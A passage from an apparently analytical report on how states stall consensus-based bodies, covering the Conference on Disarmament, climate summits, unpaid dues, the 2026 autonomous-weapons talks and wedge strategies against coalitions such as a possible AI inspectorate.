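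Since about that time, members have expected the programme to create negotiating groups and set their mandates, so adopting what was once a timetable now means deciding each year whether to negotiate at all. Any agreement lapses when the session ends, so an opponent who gives way one year can try again to block negotiations the next. In 1998 the members set up a group to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. The group met for three weeks before the session ended, and in 1999 the members could not agree to reconvene it.

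The Conference came closest to recovery in May 2009, when it adopted a programme with a group for each of its four main issues and an explicit mandate to negotiate the fissile-material treaty. But setting meeting times for the groups required another consensus decision, which the members never reached. Cartagena doesn't say who objected. Diplomats generally name Pakistan, which feared that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stockpile. Pakistan has been open about this concern, which is a serious security interest.

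An opponent can therefore let a popular decision pass and then block the routine decision needed to carry it out. A charter could prevent this by setting the mandate and the meeting schedule in one decision, and by letting a working group continue until it finishes or the members vote to end it. UNSCOM outlasted its critics on the Security Council because its mandate worked that way.

Linking issues gives members another way to block decisions. From 1995, several states refused to set up a group on one subject unless the Conference also set one up on another. The United States wanted the fissile-material talks but rejected groups on an arms race in space and on guarantees for states without nuclear weapons. Russia and China would not accept the fissile-material group without one on space. Linking the issues let each country say truthfully that it was ready to negotiate.

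Linking subjects can make agreement on any of them much less likely. If each of four subjects had a 70 percent chance of winning consensus, independently of the others, the chance that at least one got through would be over 99 percent. If the members insisted on all four or none, that chance would drop to 24 percent. Linking can also help, since a package may win over a state that would have rejected its parts, and the 2009 programme was a package of that kind. Linking is more suspicious when a member adds a new condition each time the others meet the last one.

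A president can also stall a proposal quietly, by choosing not to put it to the members. The presidency rotates among the members in alphabetical order, changing every four working weeks. Reaching Critical Will's *No action on CD/1952* reports that in June 2013 Iran, as outgoing president, took no action on a draft programme to which nobody had formally objected. Algeria and Cuba asked the next president to keep working on it. But Russia, Germany and New Zealand understood that it had no consensus anyway, so Iran may only have been sparing the members a pointless defeat. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a president is doing that or stalling. A rule that every draft goes to the members after a fixed number of days would at least make any objector speak up.

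Objectors have good reason to stay quiet if someone else will object for them. Ebo and Prizeman describe states that "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus, which makes the opposition look smaller than it is. If Pakistan dropped its objection, others might have to reveal theirs. The number of members openly blocking a consensus body is therefore only a minimum for the number opposed.

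### How much of this is the rule's fault?

The Conference's forerunners produced treaties by consensus during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union controlled their blocs and consensus meant, in practice, agreement between the two. In August 1975 the two governments presented identical drafts of a treaty against modifying the environment as a weapon, and the negotiations were over by the following April. Cartagena argues that the consensus rule stopped working when the blocs dissolved and members no longer trusted each other enough to compromise, but thinks political will could still revive the Conference.

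The consensus rule stayed the same while the results changed, so it can't be the only cause of the paralysis. But it does determine how much political will is needed, and consensus requires some from every member at the same time. Long paralysis makes that harder. Many governments have merged the post of disarmament ambassador with that of ambassador to the UN in Geneva, and military and scientific experts have left the city. Cartagena doubts that the Conference could begin negotiating promptly even if its members agreed to. The Conference set up groups to discuss its agenda items in 2018 and again in 2024. These have given delegates something to do, but the Conference doesn't fulfil its mandate to negotiate by only holding discussions.

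The members saw the danger early and tried to contain it by vetting newcomers. In 1996, 23 states were about to join, including Iraq, which was under UN sanctions. The United States, with Russian and British support, insisted that they first promise not to use the consensus rule to obstruct the Conference. The newcomers signed a joint letter, but the pledge was unlikely to work on its terms. It expired after two years for states not under binding UN measures, five states that joined in 1999 promised nothing, and the United States and Russia, which were already linking issues themselves, did not take it.

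Few members want to give up the consensus rule. Fihn's *CD discusses revitalisation efforts* reports that when the Conference discussed reform in August 2013, consensus was defended by Pakistan, Russia, Iran, India, Algeria and the United States, governments that agree on little else. Pakistan, which held the last presidency of the 2026 session, also blamed a worsening security environment, according to APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026).

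The best argument for consensus is that a disarmament treaty needs the consent of the states that have the weapons. In 2017, supporters of a treaty banning nuclear weapons negotiated it under rules that allowed voting, and 122 states voted for it. None of the nuclear-armed states took part, and France complained that the treaty would not dismantle a single weapon. The Conference on Disarmament includes those states but has not agreed on such a treaty. An AI inspectorate would also have to choose between voting for rules that key states may reject and seeking a consensus that they can block. The talks on autonomous weapons, which also run on consensus, already face this choice.

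Allowing a vote when consensus fails may not prevent deadlock. The review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, may adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority once efforts at consensus have failed and 48 hours have passed, but they have never done so. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document over its language on Ukraine. Most members think a document adopted without consensus would carry little political weight, and a president who shares that view will never call a vote.

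A UN conference on small arms used its option to vote in 2018, after two states objected to paragraphs on ammunition. The members voted on those paragraphs and then adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none. Later meetings returned to consensus, so the vote evidently did not end the habit of seeking agreement. This is modest evidence, because paragraphs on ammunition in a political declaration do not threaten any member's survival.

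Delegations can also object without blocking. In July 2025 the United States let a UN working group on cybersecurity adopt its final report but dissociated itself from four paragraphs, partly because they mentioned gender and the UN's development goals. Ebo and Prizeman worry that this encourages states to pick the parts of an agreement they like. That is a real problem for a treaty with binding limits, but an AI institute is probably better off issuing technical guidance that some members partly reject than issuing none.

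### Fourteen tactics from the climate talks

The fullest list of stalling methods covers the UN climate talks. The Climate Social Science Network, an association of scholars based at Brown University, published it shortly before the COP30 summit of November 2025. *Climate Obstruction in the UNFCCC* (2025) arranges 14 tactics from more to less overt, starting with outright rejection. Grouping them by what the blocker targets makes the list easier to apply to other bodies.

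| Target | Tactics on the list |
|---|---|
| Agenda and procedure | Manipulating the agenda; procedural delay; moving an issue to another forum; confining an issue to its technical side |
| Text | Outright rejection; diluting or reopening agreed terms; offering voluntary measures or future technology in place of binding rules; demanding a faultless policy, or accepting only what seems feasible |
| Science | Denying the credibility of findings; calling change impossible; blocking the collection or reporting of data |
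| Coalition | Saying that others should act first; diverting attention to other worthy causes |
| Exhaustion | Reducing transparency through closed or parallel meetings and all-night sessions |

Members can use the agenda to block an issue, as developed countries did at climate talks in June 2025. Developing countries wanted a separate item on the duty of developed countries to provide climate finance. The developed countries replied that the talks already dealt with the matter elsewhere, and the item stayed off the agenda. CSSN calls this venue shifting. Supporters of a blocked treaty also shift forums to rescue it, but here the aim is to keep the issue where little will happen to it.

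De Pryck and colleagues recount that, during the negotiations for the 2015 Paris Agreement, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters lobbied against any long-term goal containing the word "carbon". That ruled out "decarbonization", "carbon neutrality" and "low carbon economies", and with them a clear reference to burning fossil fuels as the main cause of warming.

At the 2018 UN climate summit, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a sentence "welcoming" a scientific report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, because they thought the word would imply support for a 1.5°C limit. They could object to the sentence without refuting the report. An AI body that publishes an annual scientific assessment could avoid such a dispute by letting its experts release the text without governments having to decide whether to welcome it.

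Many developing countries badly wanted progress on adapting to climate change. Saudi Arabia, which belongs to the same negotiating bloc, slowed that progress by making it conditional on talks about the economic harm that climate policy might do to countries such as itself. CSSN would count this as taking an agenda item hostage, and it closely resembles the linking of issues in the Conference on Disarmament. But the pressure fell on Saudi Arabia's own partners, who had to support its demand to advance their own.

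When talks run late, large delegations that can stay to the end have an advantage. The COP31 summit in Antalya, Turkey, ran nearly 48 hours past its scheduled end in November 2026, the longest overrun on record, and many delegations were leaving while others were still arguing. The organisers called the final session partly because they feared losing the quorum, the minimum attendance for valid decisions. Fixed closing times would help small delegations, but would also let a member block a decision by stalling until time ran out.

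COP31 ended without its planned overall agreement. The news agency AFP's report *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (The New Indian Express, 2026) says that the European Union, Panama and several island states rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels, and that a late, veiled reference to phasing them out satisfied too few countries. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, wanted "all solutions on the table", including carbon capture. The summit still adopted decisions on several narrower subjects.

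Accounts differ on who blocked the Antalya pact at COP 31. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the Third World Network, a group that champions developing countries, blames the European Union. It says many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its faults. The Europeans could answer that the oil exporters had kept fossil fuels out of the text. Both camps could name a draft they would sign, so on the evidence so far this looks more like a real disagreement than sabotage. The disagreement stopped the pact because the consensus rule let either camp block the other's version.

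### What the list cannot show about intent

CSSN drew its 14 tactics from three earlier pieces of research: the review by De Pryck and colleagues, a study of common arguments for delaying climate action, and a study of how countries resisted paying for climate damage. The last already listed 14 tactics of its own, based on documents, interviews and observation of the talks. Climate and Development Lab's *The CDL Field Guide To Obstruction of Loss and Damage Finance* presents them as ways developed countries resisted paying. CSSN took its examples from the same research, published bulletins on the negotiations, and its authors' observations.

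This method is reasonable for learning what obstruction looks like but poor for identifying who is obstructing. The researchers started from conduct they already considered obstructive and did not compare it with that of delegations that wanted a deal. Cooperative negotiators also ask for translations, reopen definitions and push items to the next meeting. Without knowing how often they do so, nobody can say how strongly any of these tactics suggests bad faith.

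Some of the categories are also so broad that any party could be accused of them. One tactic covers both holding out for a perfect policy and settling for what seems feasible, so an observer at COP31 could have accused the European Union of it whether the EU rejected the text, as it did, or accepted it. The list is more useful as a set of prompts for a chair, who can ask an objector for a reason and an alternative draft as soon as a familiar tactic appears, without guessing at motives.

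Better chairing will not remove the veto. *Overcoming Obstruction and Reimagining the Planetary Climate System at COP30*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, argues that obstruction persists because of how governments designed the climate talks, including the reliance on consensus. The talks have an agenda item on how they make decisions, but Chatterjee and Kung report that the parties failed to reach consensus on it at COP31 and put it off to the next session.

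### Withholding dues

A member can also stall a body by not paying for it. *Financial Obstruction*, by Chen and Haug, uses its title term for undermining an international organisation by withholding membership fees or paying them late, "whether deliberate or otherwise". It describes how the United States has paid only part of its share of the UN's regular budget to extract concessions from other members and UN staff. Permanent members of the Security Council have also refused to pay for parts of peacekeeping to get results they could not get through negotiation. Both practices began in the Cold War and have become more systematic. The Trump administration's selective withholding has brought on the UN's worst financial crisis in decades.

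Withholding a modest sum can do a lot of damage because most of a body's costs are hard to cut quickly. An inspectorate with a budget of $100 million might spend $80 million on salaries, laboratories and rent, and $20 million on inspections. If one member owes 22 percent of the budget, the American share of the UN's regular budget, and pays only half of what it owes, the inspectorate is short $11 million. That is only 11 percent of its budget, but if it can't reduce its fixed costs that year, it loses more than half of its inspections.

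Lower voting thresholds don't protect a body against members withholding their dues, because the other members can outvote the debtor but still won't have the money. Intent is also harder to judge than with a veto, since a poor country in arrears may be short of cash and a rich one can blame its legislature. Paying only for named activities is stronger evidence of intent, because it shows that the member can pay and has chosen which activities to leave unfunded.

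The UN Charter's penalty for unpaid dues is weak. A member can lose its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as two full years of dues, so a government can keep its vote by paying just enough to stay below that limit. An AI body could set a shorter limit, cap the share that any one member pays, and build a reserve large enough to cover a year of inspections. It could also charge AI companies a fee, but the companies could withhold it too unless national law made it compulsory.

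## What did the consensus rule do to the talks on AI weapons?

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty has 128 parties and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as mines or incendiary devices. More than half of the parties now want to negotiate a sixth, on autonomous weapons. But the parties decide everything by consensus, including each meeting's agenda, so one government can stop a meeting before it reaches the subject.

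States that wanted strict rules never had much reason to expect them from the forum. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla argues from archival records that it began as a compromise that let the major military powers save face. In the 1970s, Sweden, Mexico and other states tried to ban napalm and several other weapons at a conference that was updating the laws of war. The major powers opposed the bans but didn't want to look indifferent to the suffering these weapons caused. A separate UN conference, which produced the CCW in 1980, let them take part in talks without conceding much.

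If Mantilla is right, the forum's founders did not design it for strong rules, so consensus did not spoil it. The big powers take part because nobody can outvote them, and smaller states value the forum because the big powers take part. That may be why both camps still praise it. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the United States called the CCW the best and most credible forum for the issue, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). In the next day's transcript, Russia calls it the best possible platform.

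### Disputes over who may speak

The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2022, Russia resisted opening one of the group's meetings, alleging discriminatory barriers to its participation, and then blocked basic procedural decisions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, describes two days of deadlock, after which the Brazilian chair let delegates talk in a meeting without formal status. The chair tried to keep the recording and live stream running, but Russia blocked this and they stopped.

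Other delegations answered Russia's complaint. Switzerland said it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*. The United Kingdom recalled that pandemic travel rules had kept its own delegation and a few others away from a CCW conference in December 2021, and that those delegations had not held up the conference. The comparison shows how states with a similar grievance behaved when they wanted a meeting to go ahead.

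Russia's later objections concerned observers, a category that includes the European Union and campaign groups. Russia says that the parties have discussed the matter in detail since 2023, and that observers abuse the floor to make political accusations against states. The EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that at the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers. Russia spoke six times and fifteen other states also spoke before the meeting became informal on its first day, according to the speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024).

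A chair can sensibly rescue a discussion by moving it to an informal format, but this can also end the public record, which other members need in order to check whether an objector's reasons change over time.

The disputes also made presiding unattractive. The Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate a president for the Seventh Review Conference, which would set the CCW's work for the next five years. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) called the shortage of volunteers unsurprising, given how often states had used procedure to prevent debate. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had no candidate either. The Western group finally nominated the Swiss ambassador Julian Thöni in June 2026, five months before the conference.

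### Does existing law suffice?

In 2023, the parties told the expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group did so after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, finishing early on 5 September 2026. Its report describes what makes a weapon autonomous, affirms that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies, and calls for human judgement and control.

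Supporters of a treaty gave up a good deal for this agreement. Brazil complained that references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version, were gone, and that the language on prohibitions was weaker. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) cites a report in *The Washington Post* that American and Russian representatives had removed several safeguards.

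The supporters wanted the review conference to turn these elements into a treaty. By then, 76 states favoured negotiations, and 70 of those states were parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In October, an Irish-led coalition of 50 states proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, leading to a draft protocol that year. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises *The Guardian*'s report of the plan.

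Russia opposes a treaty because, it argues, humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions and thought autonomous weapons had big advantages that could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

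The United States based its case more on the need for time. Its delegate said the experts still had to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new legal review. The United States wanted a mandate of several years, with more sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. According to *The Guardian*, again as relayed by Bot Mutiny, Washington largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law.

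Austria answered that leaving the matter to each state would produce many national interpretations and undermine the law that everyone says applies. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would create common obligations and strengthen compliance. Mexico thought the experts had already identified what needed regulation, so another round of discussion would only repeat the last one.

Governments disagree about whether general rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, give a commander enough guidance about a machine whose behaviour is hard to predict. Brazil objected, with good reason, that the September report left out the prohibition of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit, which Brazil considers part of existing law. Governments that find existing law sufficient should not mind writing it down. The United States would reply that the work of stating exactly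 how the law applies is unfinished. That is fair, but it has become less persuasive after more than ten years of talks.

Some states that were not leading the opposition also had doubts. Singapore said it shared the hope for binding rules, but that a premature treaty without the states that develop these weapons would hardly be effective. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

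### The review conference, day by day

Russia had let the September meeting confirm its rules of procedure on the condition that observers made no accusations against states. It said the confirmation would be void if anyone ignored this condition, and that its consent set no precedent. This left Russia free to raise the same objection in November.

Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that two annual meetings on mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war, held on 12 and 13 November, ended without even adopting an agenda. Russia wanted observers to speak only in a single slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". If any party alleged a breach, the whole slot would end. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and Germany and others objected that it would let one delegation take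 over the president's powers. The United States also objected to the conditions.

When the review conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda, again over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The talks went ahead informally to get around the veto, without the EU and other observers, according to Politico's reporting in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

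On Tuesday, Pakistan told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on one decision the conference had to make. Pakistan defends the consensus rule in the Conference on Disarmament, so governments evidently judge the rule by what it protects in each forum.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording of a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 through the closed meetings. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the proposal, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, every operative part was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording.

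| When | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
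| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Løvold's organisation, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and parts of this account rest on what delegates said in the corridors, but other reports agree on the result. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The experts have until 2028 to deliver their report, and Politico found no reference to a legally binding instrument in the decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the deal as an agreement to extend discussions for two more years.

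The verbs in the table had been used before. "Consider and formulate", the alternative that appeared on Thursday, came from the 2023 mandate. In 2021, the parties had told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as the United Nations (2022) recorded, and no negotiations followed. The object of the verb has progressed, however, from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The change in wording gives some support to the half-full view, but at this rate the weapons will be in wide use long before any rules take effect.

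A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states that wanted a treaty softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The expert group had completed its mandate, so without a new decision its work would have ended, which put pressure on the majority. In September, Brazil had called a mere continuation of the existing talks unacceptable, and Panama had doubted whether they were worth the expense, but neither country blocked a result that did little more than continue them.

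The majority may have had more leverage than it used. Russia and the United States had both said in September that they wanted a new mandate, and Russia had warned that discussing the issue in other forums would be counterproductive. If the talks had collapsed completely, a move to other forums would have become more likely, so both countries also had something to lose. But delegates negotiating at three in the morning could hardly be sure that Russia would see it that way.

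### Was it deliberate obstruction?

On the substance, Russia and the United States look like honest opponents of a treaty. Both said in advance what they would accept. Russia would accept a group that remained a forum for discussion, and the United States would accept a longer programme of expert work. Russia kept to the same argument about existing law, and both countries eventually agreed to a text. They used the veto for its intended purpose, to protect what they saw as their interests.

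Russia's conduct on procedure looks worse. In 2022 it complained about barriers to its own participation, and in later years about the behaviour of observers, but each time the talks lost time and moved off the record. Its terms in November 2026 also went well beyond its complaint. A president could have dealt with political accusations by calling speakers to order, but Russia wanted any single party to be able to silence all the observers.

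Even so, the evidence doesn't establish that Russia raised the observer issue to stop an AI weapons treaty. It used the same objection to stop the meetings on mines and explosive remnants, where that treaty was not at stake, which suggests that it really was angry about the EU's criticism. But if Russia already planned to disrupt the review conference a few days later, those meetings would also have been a convenient rehearsal, and it may have had both motives.

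The final night is just as hard to interpret. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions that would allow "negotiations" of any kind. A diplomat without instructions cannot agree, but a ministry that wants to block a decision can withhold instructions on purpose. The other parties could have asked each government in September for its written position on the word "negotiate". That would not have changed Russia's answer, but it would have exposed the problem while ministers still had two months to discuss it.

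Russia and the United States are among the leading developers of AI weapons, so they benefit from having no new rules whether or not their legal argument is sincere. The fact that they gain from delay is therefore weak evidence that they are stalling on purpose.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that, besides Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. If Russia had given way, some of these countries might have had to object openly.

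The consensus rule may not explain the whole outcome, because a two-thirds rule might not have produced a treaty mandate either. Two thirds of the 128 parties is 86, and only 70 were on record as supporting negotiations. If only votes for and against counted, those 70 would have been enough as long as no more than 35 parties voted against, so at least 23 of the other 58 would have had to abstain or stay away. A simple majority of all parties is 65, so the 70 supporters would have been enough under that rule. A vote on procedure would have made a more certain difference. Few states defended Russia's terms for observers, so the conference could have adopted its agenda on the first morning.

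### What the majority can do now

The supporters can stay in the CCW until 2028 and try to turn the "instrument" into a binding protocol. This would keep the military powers in the talks, and supporters could build on a description of autonomous weapons that Russia and the United States have already accepted. But the protocol would again need consensus, and the wording of the new mandate lets opponents argue that nobody promised one.

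Article 8 of the convention lets parties start negotiations without consensus. Any party can propose a protocol, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If at least 65 agree, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains. Panama suggested exploring this route in September.

The 70 supporters would be just enough. If six of them changed their minds or failed to reply, the proposal would fall short, so an opponent would need to influence only a handful of governments. The veto might also return when states came to adopt the new protocol. Under Article 8, new protocols are adopted in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, and Russia would surely insist that this means consensus is required again.

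The UN General Assembly can open negotiations by a vote. It passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and 21 states sponsored a further draft, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). A group of willing states could also negotiate on its own, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. The weekend before the review conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare such a parallel process.

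South Africa supported a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, arguing that competing forums would deepen divisions. Singapore's objection is also stronger against a treaty made outside the CCW, since the main developers of these weapons would probably not join. Such a treaty might still influence them by making some weapons harder to defend in public or to sell, but it could not give anyone the right to inspect their arsenals.

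The supporters don't have to choose yet. They could take part in the expert group and also schedule a conference elsewhere for soon after the group's 2028 deadline, to be held if the group produces nothing binding. Deadlock would then lead to negotiations that Russia and the United States could not veto, instead of another extension. The threat would work only if enough states were ready to attend without those two, and the retreat in Geneva gives both powers some reason to doubt that.

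## How can an opponent split a coalition?

A majority that goes ahead without the objectors must stay united, and an opponent may find it easier to draw away a few members than to defeat the whole group. Political scientists call this a wedge strategy, a policy of preventing, weakening or breaking up an opposing coalition. The state that attempts it is the divider, and the member it tries to influence is the target. Targets rarely change sides, but the divider often needs the target only to stay neutral or to break with its partners on a single issue.

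### Concessions and threats

Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that the wedge strategies most likely to matter use selective accommodation, which means making concessions to one member but not the rest. A state on the defensive can use it to neutralise a lesser enemy that might otherwise join the main one. An expansionist state can use it to isolate a victim by giving possible rescuers a reason to stay out.

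Crawford considers threats less effective than concessions, because a threatened state has more reason to stay close to its partners. He thinks concessions work best when the divider asks for something modest and encourages the target to keep doing what it already does. A neutral country gives up less by staying neutral than an ally does by deserting.

Germany discovered the risk of threats in the Moroccan crisis of 1904–06. Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg (2022) studied the case for the American research organisation CNA in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*. In April 1904, Britain and France agreed to respect each other's interests in Egypt and Morocco. Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to show France that Britain would not come to its aid, so in March 1905 he spoke up for Morocco's independence at the Moroccan port of Tangier. At first this worked. Britain was reluctant to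 risk a war over Morocco, and the French prime minister dismissed his foreign minister and offered Germany direct talks.

Germany refused the talks and demanded an international conference, which alarmed Britain. France meanwhile won support from Britain, Russia, Italy and Spain by making concessions. The 1906 conference favoured France, and the partnership that Germany had tried to break grew stronger. But Germany's threat had made France willing to negotiate, and Germany might have won if it had accepted the offer of talks.

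Izumikawa's *To Coerce or Reward?* (2013) replies that enough threats have succeeded to contradict Crawford's claim. Dividers usually prefer rewards, he argues, but turn to coercion when they face a grave threat and lack "reward power", the ability to give the target what it wants. In 1953, for example, the United States kept up its trade embargo on China, which led China to ask the Soviet Union for more help while the Soviets were struggling to meet their own people's needs. The friction contributed to the later Sino-Soviet split, even though the embargo offered neither ally a reward for leaving.

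### What it costs to break a coalition

*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) argues that the maxim covers several related mechanisms, and analyses them using two standard games. In a stag hunt, the hunters catch the stag only if they all take part, and anyone who hunts it alone goes hungry. In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, each player could gain by cheating today but would lose the others' cooperation afterwards. The divider is an outsider who suffers if the players cooperate, and who can try to stop them by means such as sabotaging their communications, paying bribes or imposing penalties.

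Suppose three governments set up an AI inspectorate that works only if all three take part. Each gains 6 if they all stay. A government that leaves gets 0, and one that stays after another has left gets −3, because it is still paying for inspections that no longer work. An opponent can pay one government 7 to leave, more than the 6 it would get by staying. The other two are then better off leaving with 0 than staying with −3, so they leave without being paid, and the opponent has spent 7 to break up a coalition worth 18 to its members.

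If the inspectorate keeps its full value with two members, the other two lose nothing when one leaves. The divider must then pay a second government 7 as well, leaving the third on its own, so the price of breaking the coalition rises to 14. As with a blocking minority, the divider needs only enough members to leave the rest one short of the required number.

An opponent may not have to pay anyone if it can make the members doubt each other. In the coalition that needs all three members, a government that puts the chance of both partners staying at *p* expects 6*p* − 3(1 − *p*) from staying, which is better than leaving only if *p* is above one third. If it treats its partners' decisions as independent, it must think each is at least 58 percent likely to stay. A rumour that lowers this estimate to 50 percent is enough to make it leave. If the coalition needs only two members, the government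 should stay as long as it thinks each partner is at least 19 percent likely to stay.

An opponent can use penalties instead of bribes. Threatening a government with a loss of 7 if it stays has the same effect as offering it 7 to leave, and the opponent doesn't have to carry out a threat that succeeds. But Crawford's objection is that a threat may convince the target that it needs its partners' protection. If that raises the value of staying from 6 to 10, a penalty of 7 is no longer enough.

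In a repeated game, members' expectations about the future also matter. Suppose two governments share what they learn from testing AI models, though each is tempted to hide bad news about its own companies. Each gets 3 a year if both share and 1 if neither does. One that hides its findings while the other shares gets 5 that year, but the sharing then ends for good. If *d* is the chance that the arrangement continues from one year to the next, sharing is at least as good as hiding when 3 ÷ (1 − *d*) is at least 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), so *d* must be at least 50 percent. If a divider offers a one-off bonus of 2 for hiding findings, *d* must be at least 67 percent. A body whose members doubt that it will survive its next mandate renewal is therefore easier to split.

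A larger coalition can be easier to split. Spier and Che (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, studied a defendant who negotiates with several plaintiffs when going to court has fixed costs. The defendant divides the plaintiffs and settles for less than their claims are jointly worth, and the plaintiffs do worse when there are more of them or when the defendant approaches them one after another. Fixed costs could weaken an inspectorate too. Ten members sharing a budget of $100 million pay $10 million each, but if four leave, the other six pay almost $17 million each and have more reason to leave too.

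Dividing a group is not always harmful. Competition authorities divide cartels by offering leniency to the first company that confesses. A government that sees an AI inspectorate as a club of rich countries protecting their lead might defend trying to split it on similar grounds.

### Stalin, Mussolini and Franco

In *The Power to Divide* (2022), a survey of diplomacy around both world wars, Crawford concludes that dividers do best when they make credible concessions to their enemies' allies or likely allies. Germany made such concessions to the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939, while Britain and France were still negotiating an alliance with it. Overy points out in *Multilateral Relations and Security Crises in the 1930s* that no fixed alliance system committed states to help each other militarily until the very eve of the war. Germany therefore only had to keep the Soviet Union out of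 a coalition, which is easier than removing an established member.

The British and French delegates who went to Moscow in August 1939 could not promise the Red Army passage through Poland, because the Polish government refused. Germany could offer Stalin territory, and it gave up little by doing so because most of the land belonged to other countries. On 23 August, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that divided Eastern Europe between them. Germany invaded Poland nine days later and could then turn west without fear of a war on two fronts.

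Poland's refusal shows how a state's friends can limit what it can offer. The National Interest's *Getting Smart About Dividing America's Adversaries*, a commentary on Crawford's work, describes the same difficulty in American policy today, where small allies object to deals with states they fear and domestic politics gives their objections force.

Britain tried selective accommodation with Italy and failed. In April 1938 it agreed to recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia, but Mussolini signed a military alliance with Germany in May 1939. Italy stayed out of the war at first, which kept British hopes alive, then declared war on 10 June 1940, when France was close to defeat. *Italy Through the Looking Glass*, a thesis on British intelligence and policy, describes the declaration as the end of an illusion that Italian policy would suit Britain's strategic needs. Britain had probably offered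 too little, because Mussolini already held Ethiopia and much of what he wanted next belonged to Britain or France.

Britain had more success with Spain in 1940–41, although Franco sympathised with Germany and Italy and owed them for their help in the Spanish Civil War. Britain and the United States offered his nearly bankrupt government economic aid to stay out of the war. Wallsh and colleagues think this probably kept German forces from taking Gibraltar. Germany wanted more from Turkey in 1941, and Crawford counts its attempt to win the country over as a failure. Both results fit the advice to ask for little, but the civil war had exhausted Spain, which might have stayed out anyway.

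### Six attempts on American alliances

Wallsh and colleagues also examined six recent attempts by Russia and China to weaken American alliances. They add subversion to rewards and coercion as a third method. Subversion works through the target's domestic politics, for example by bribing officials or spreading false stories.

| Divider and target | Method | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
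| Russia and Germany, 2014–2018 | Rewards, then subversion | Germany urged restraint early in the Ukraine crisis, then organised European opposition to Russia | Failure |
| Russia and Greece, 2018–2019 | Subversion | Greece expelled two Russian diplomats and let North Macedonia join NATO | Failure |
| Russia and Turkey, 2016–2019 | Rewards | Turkey bought Russian air defences and lost its place in the American F-35 fighter programme | Success |
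| China and South Korea, 2013–2017 | Rewards, then coercion | South Korea accepted an American missile-defence system but promised limits on further cooperation | Mixed |
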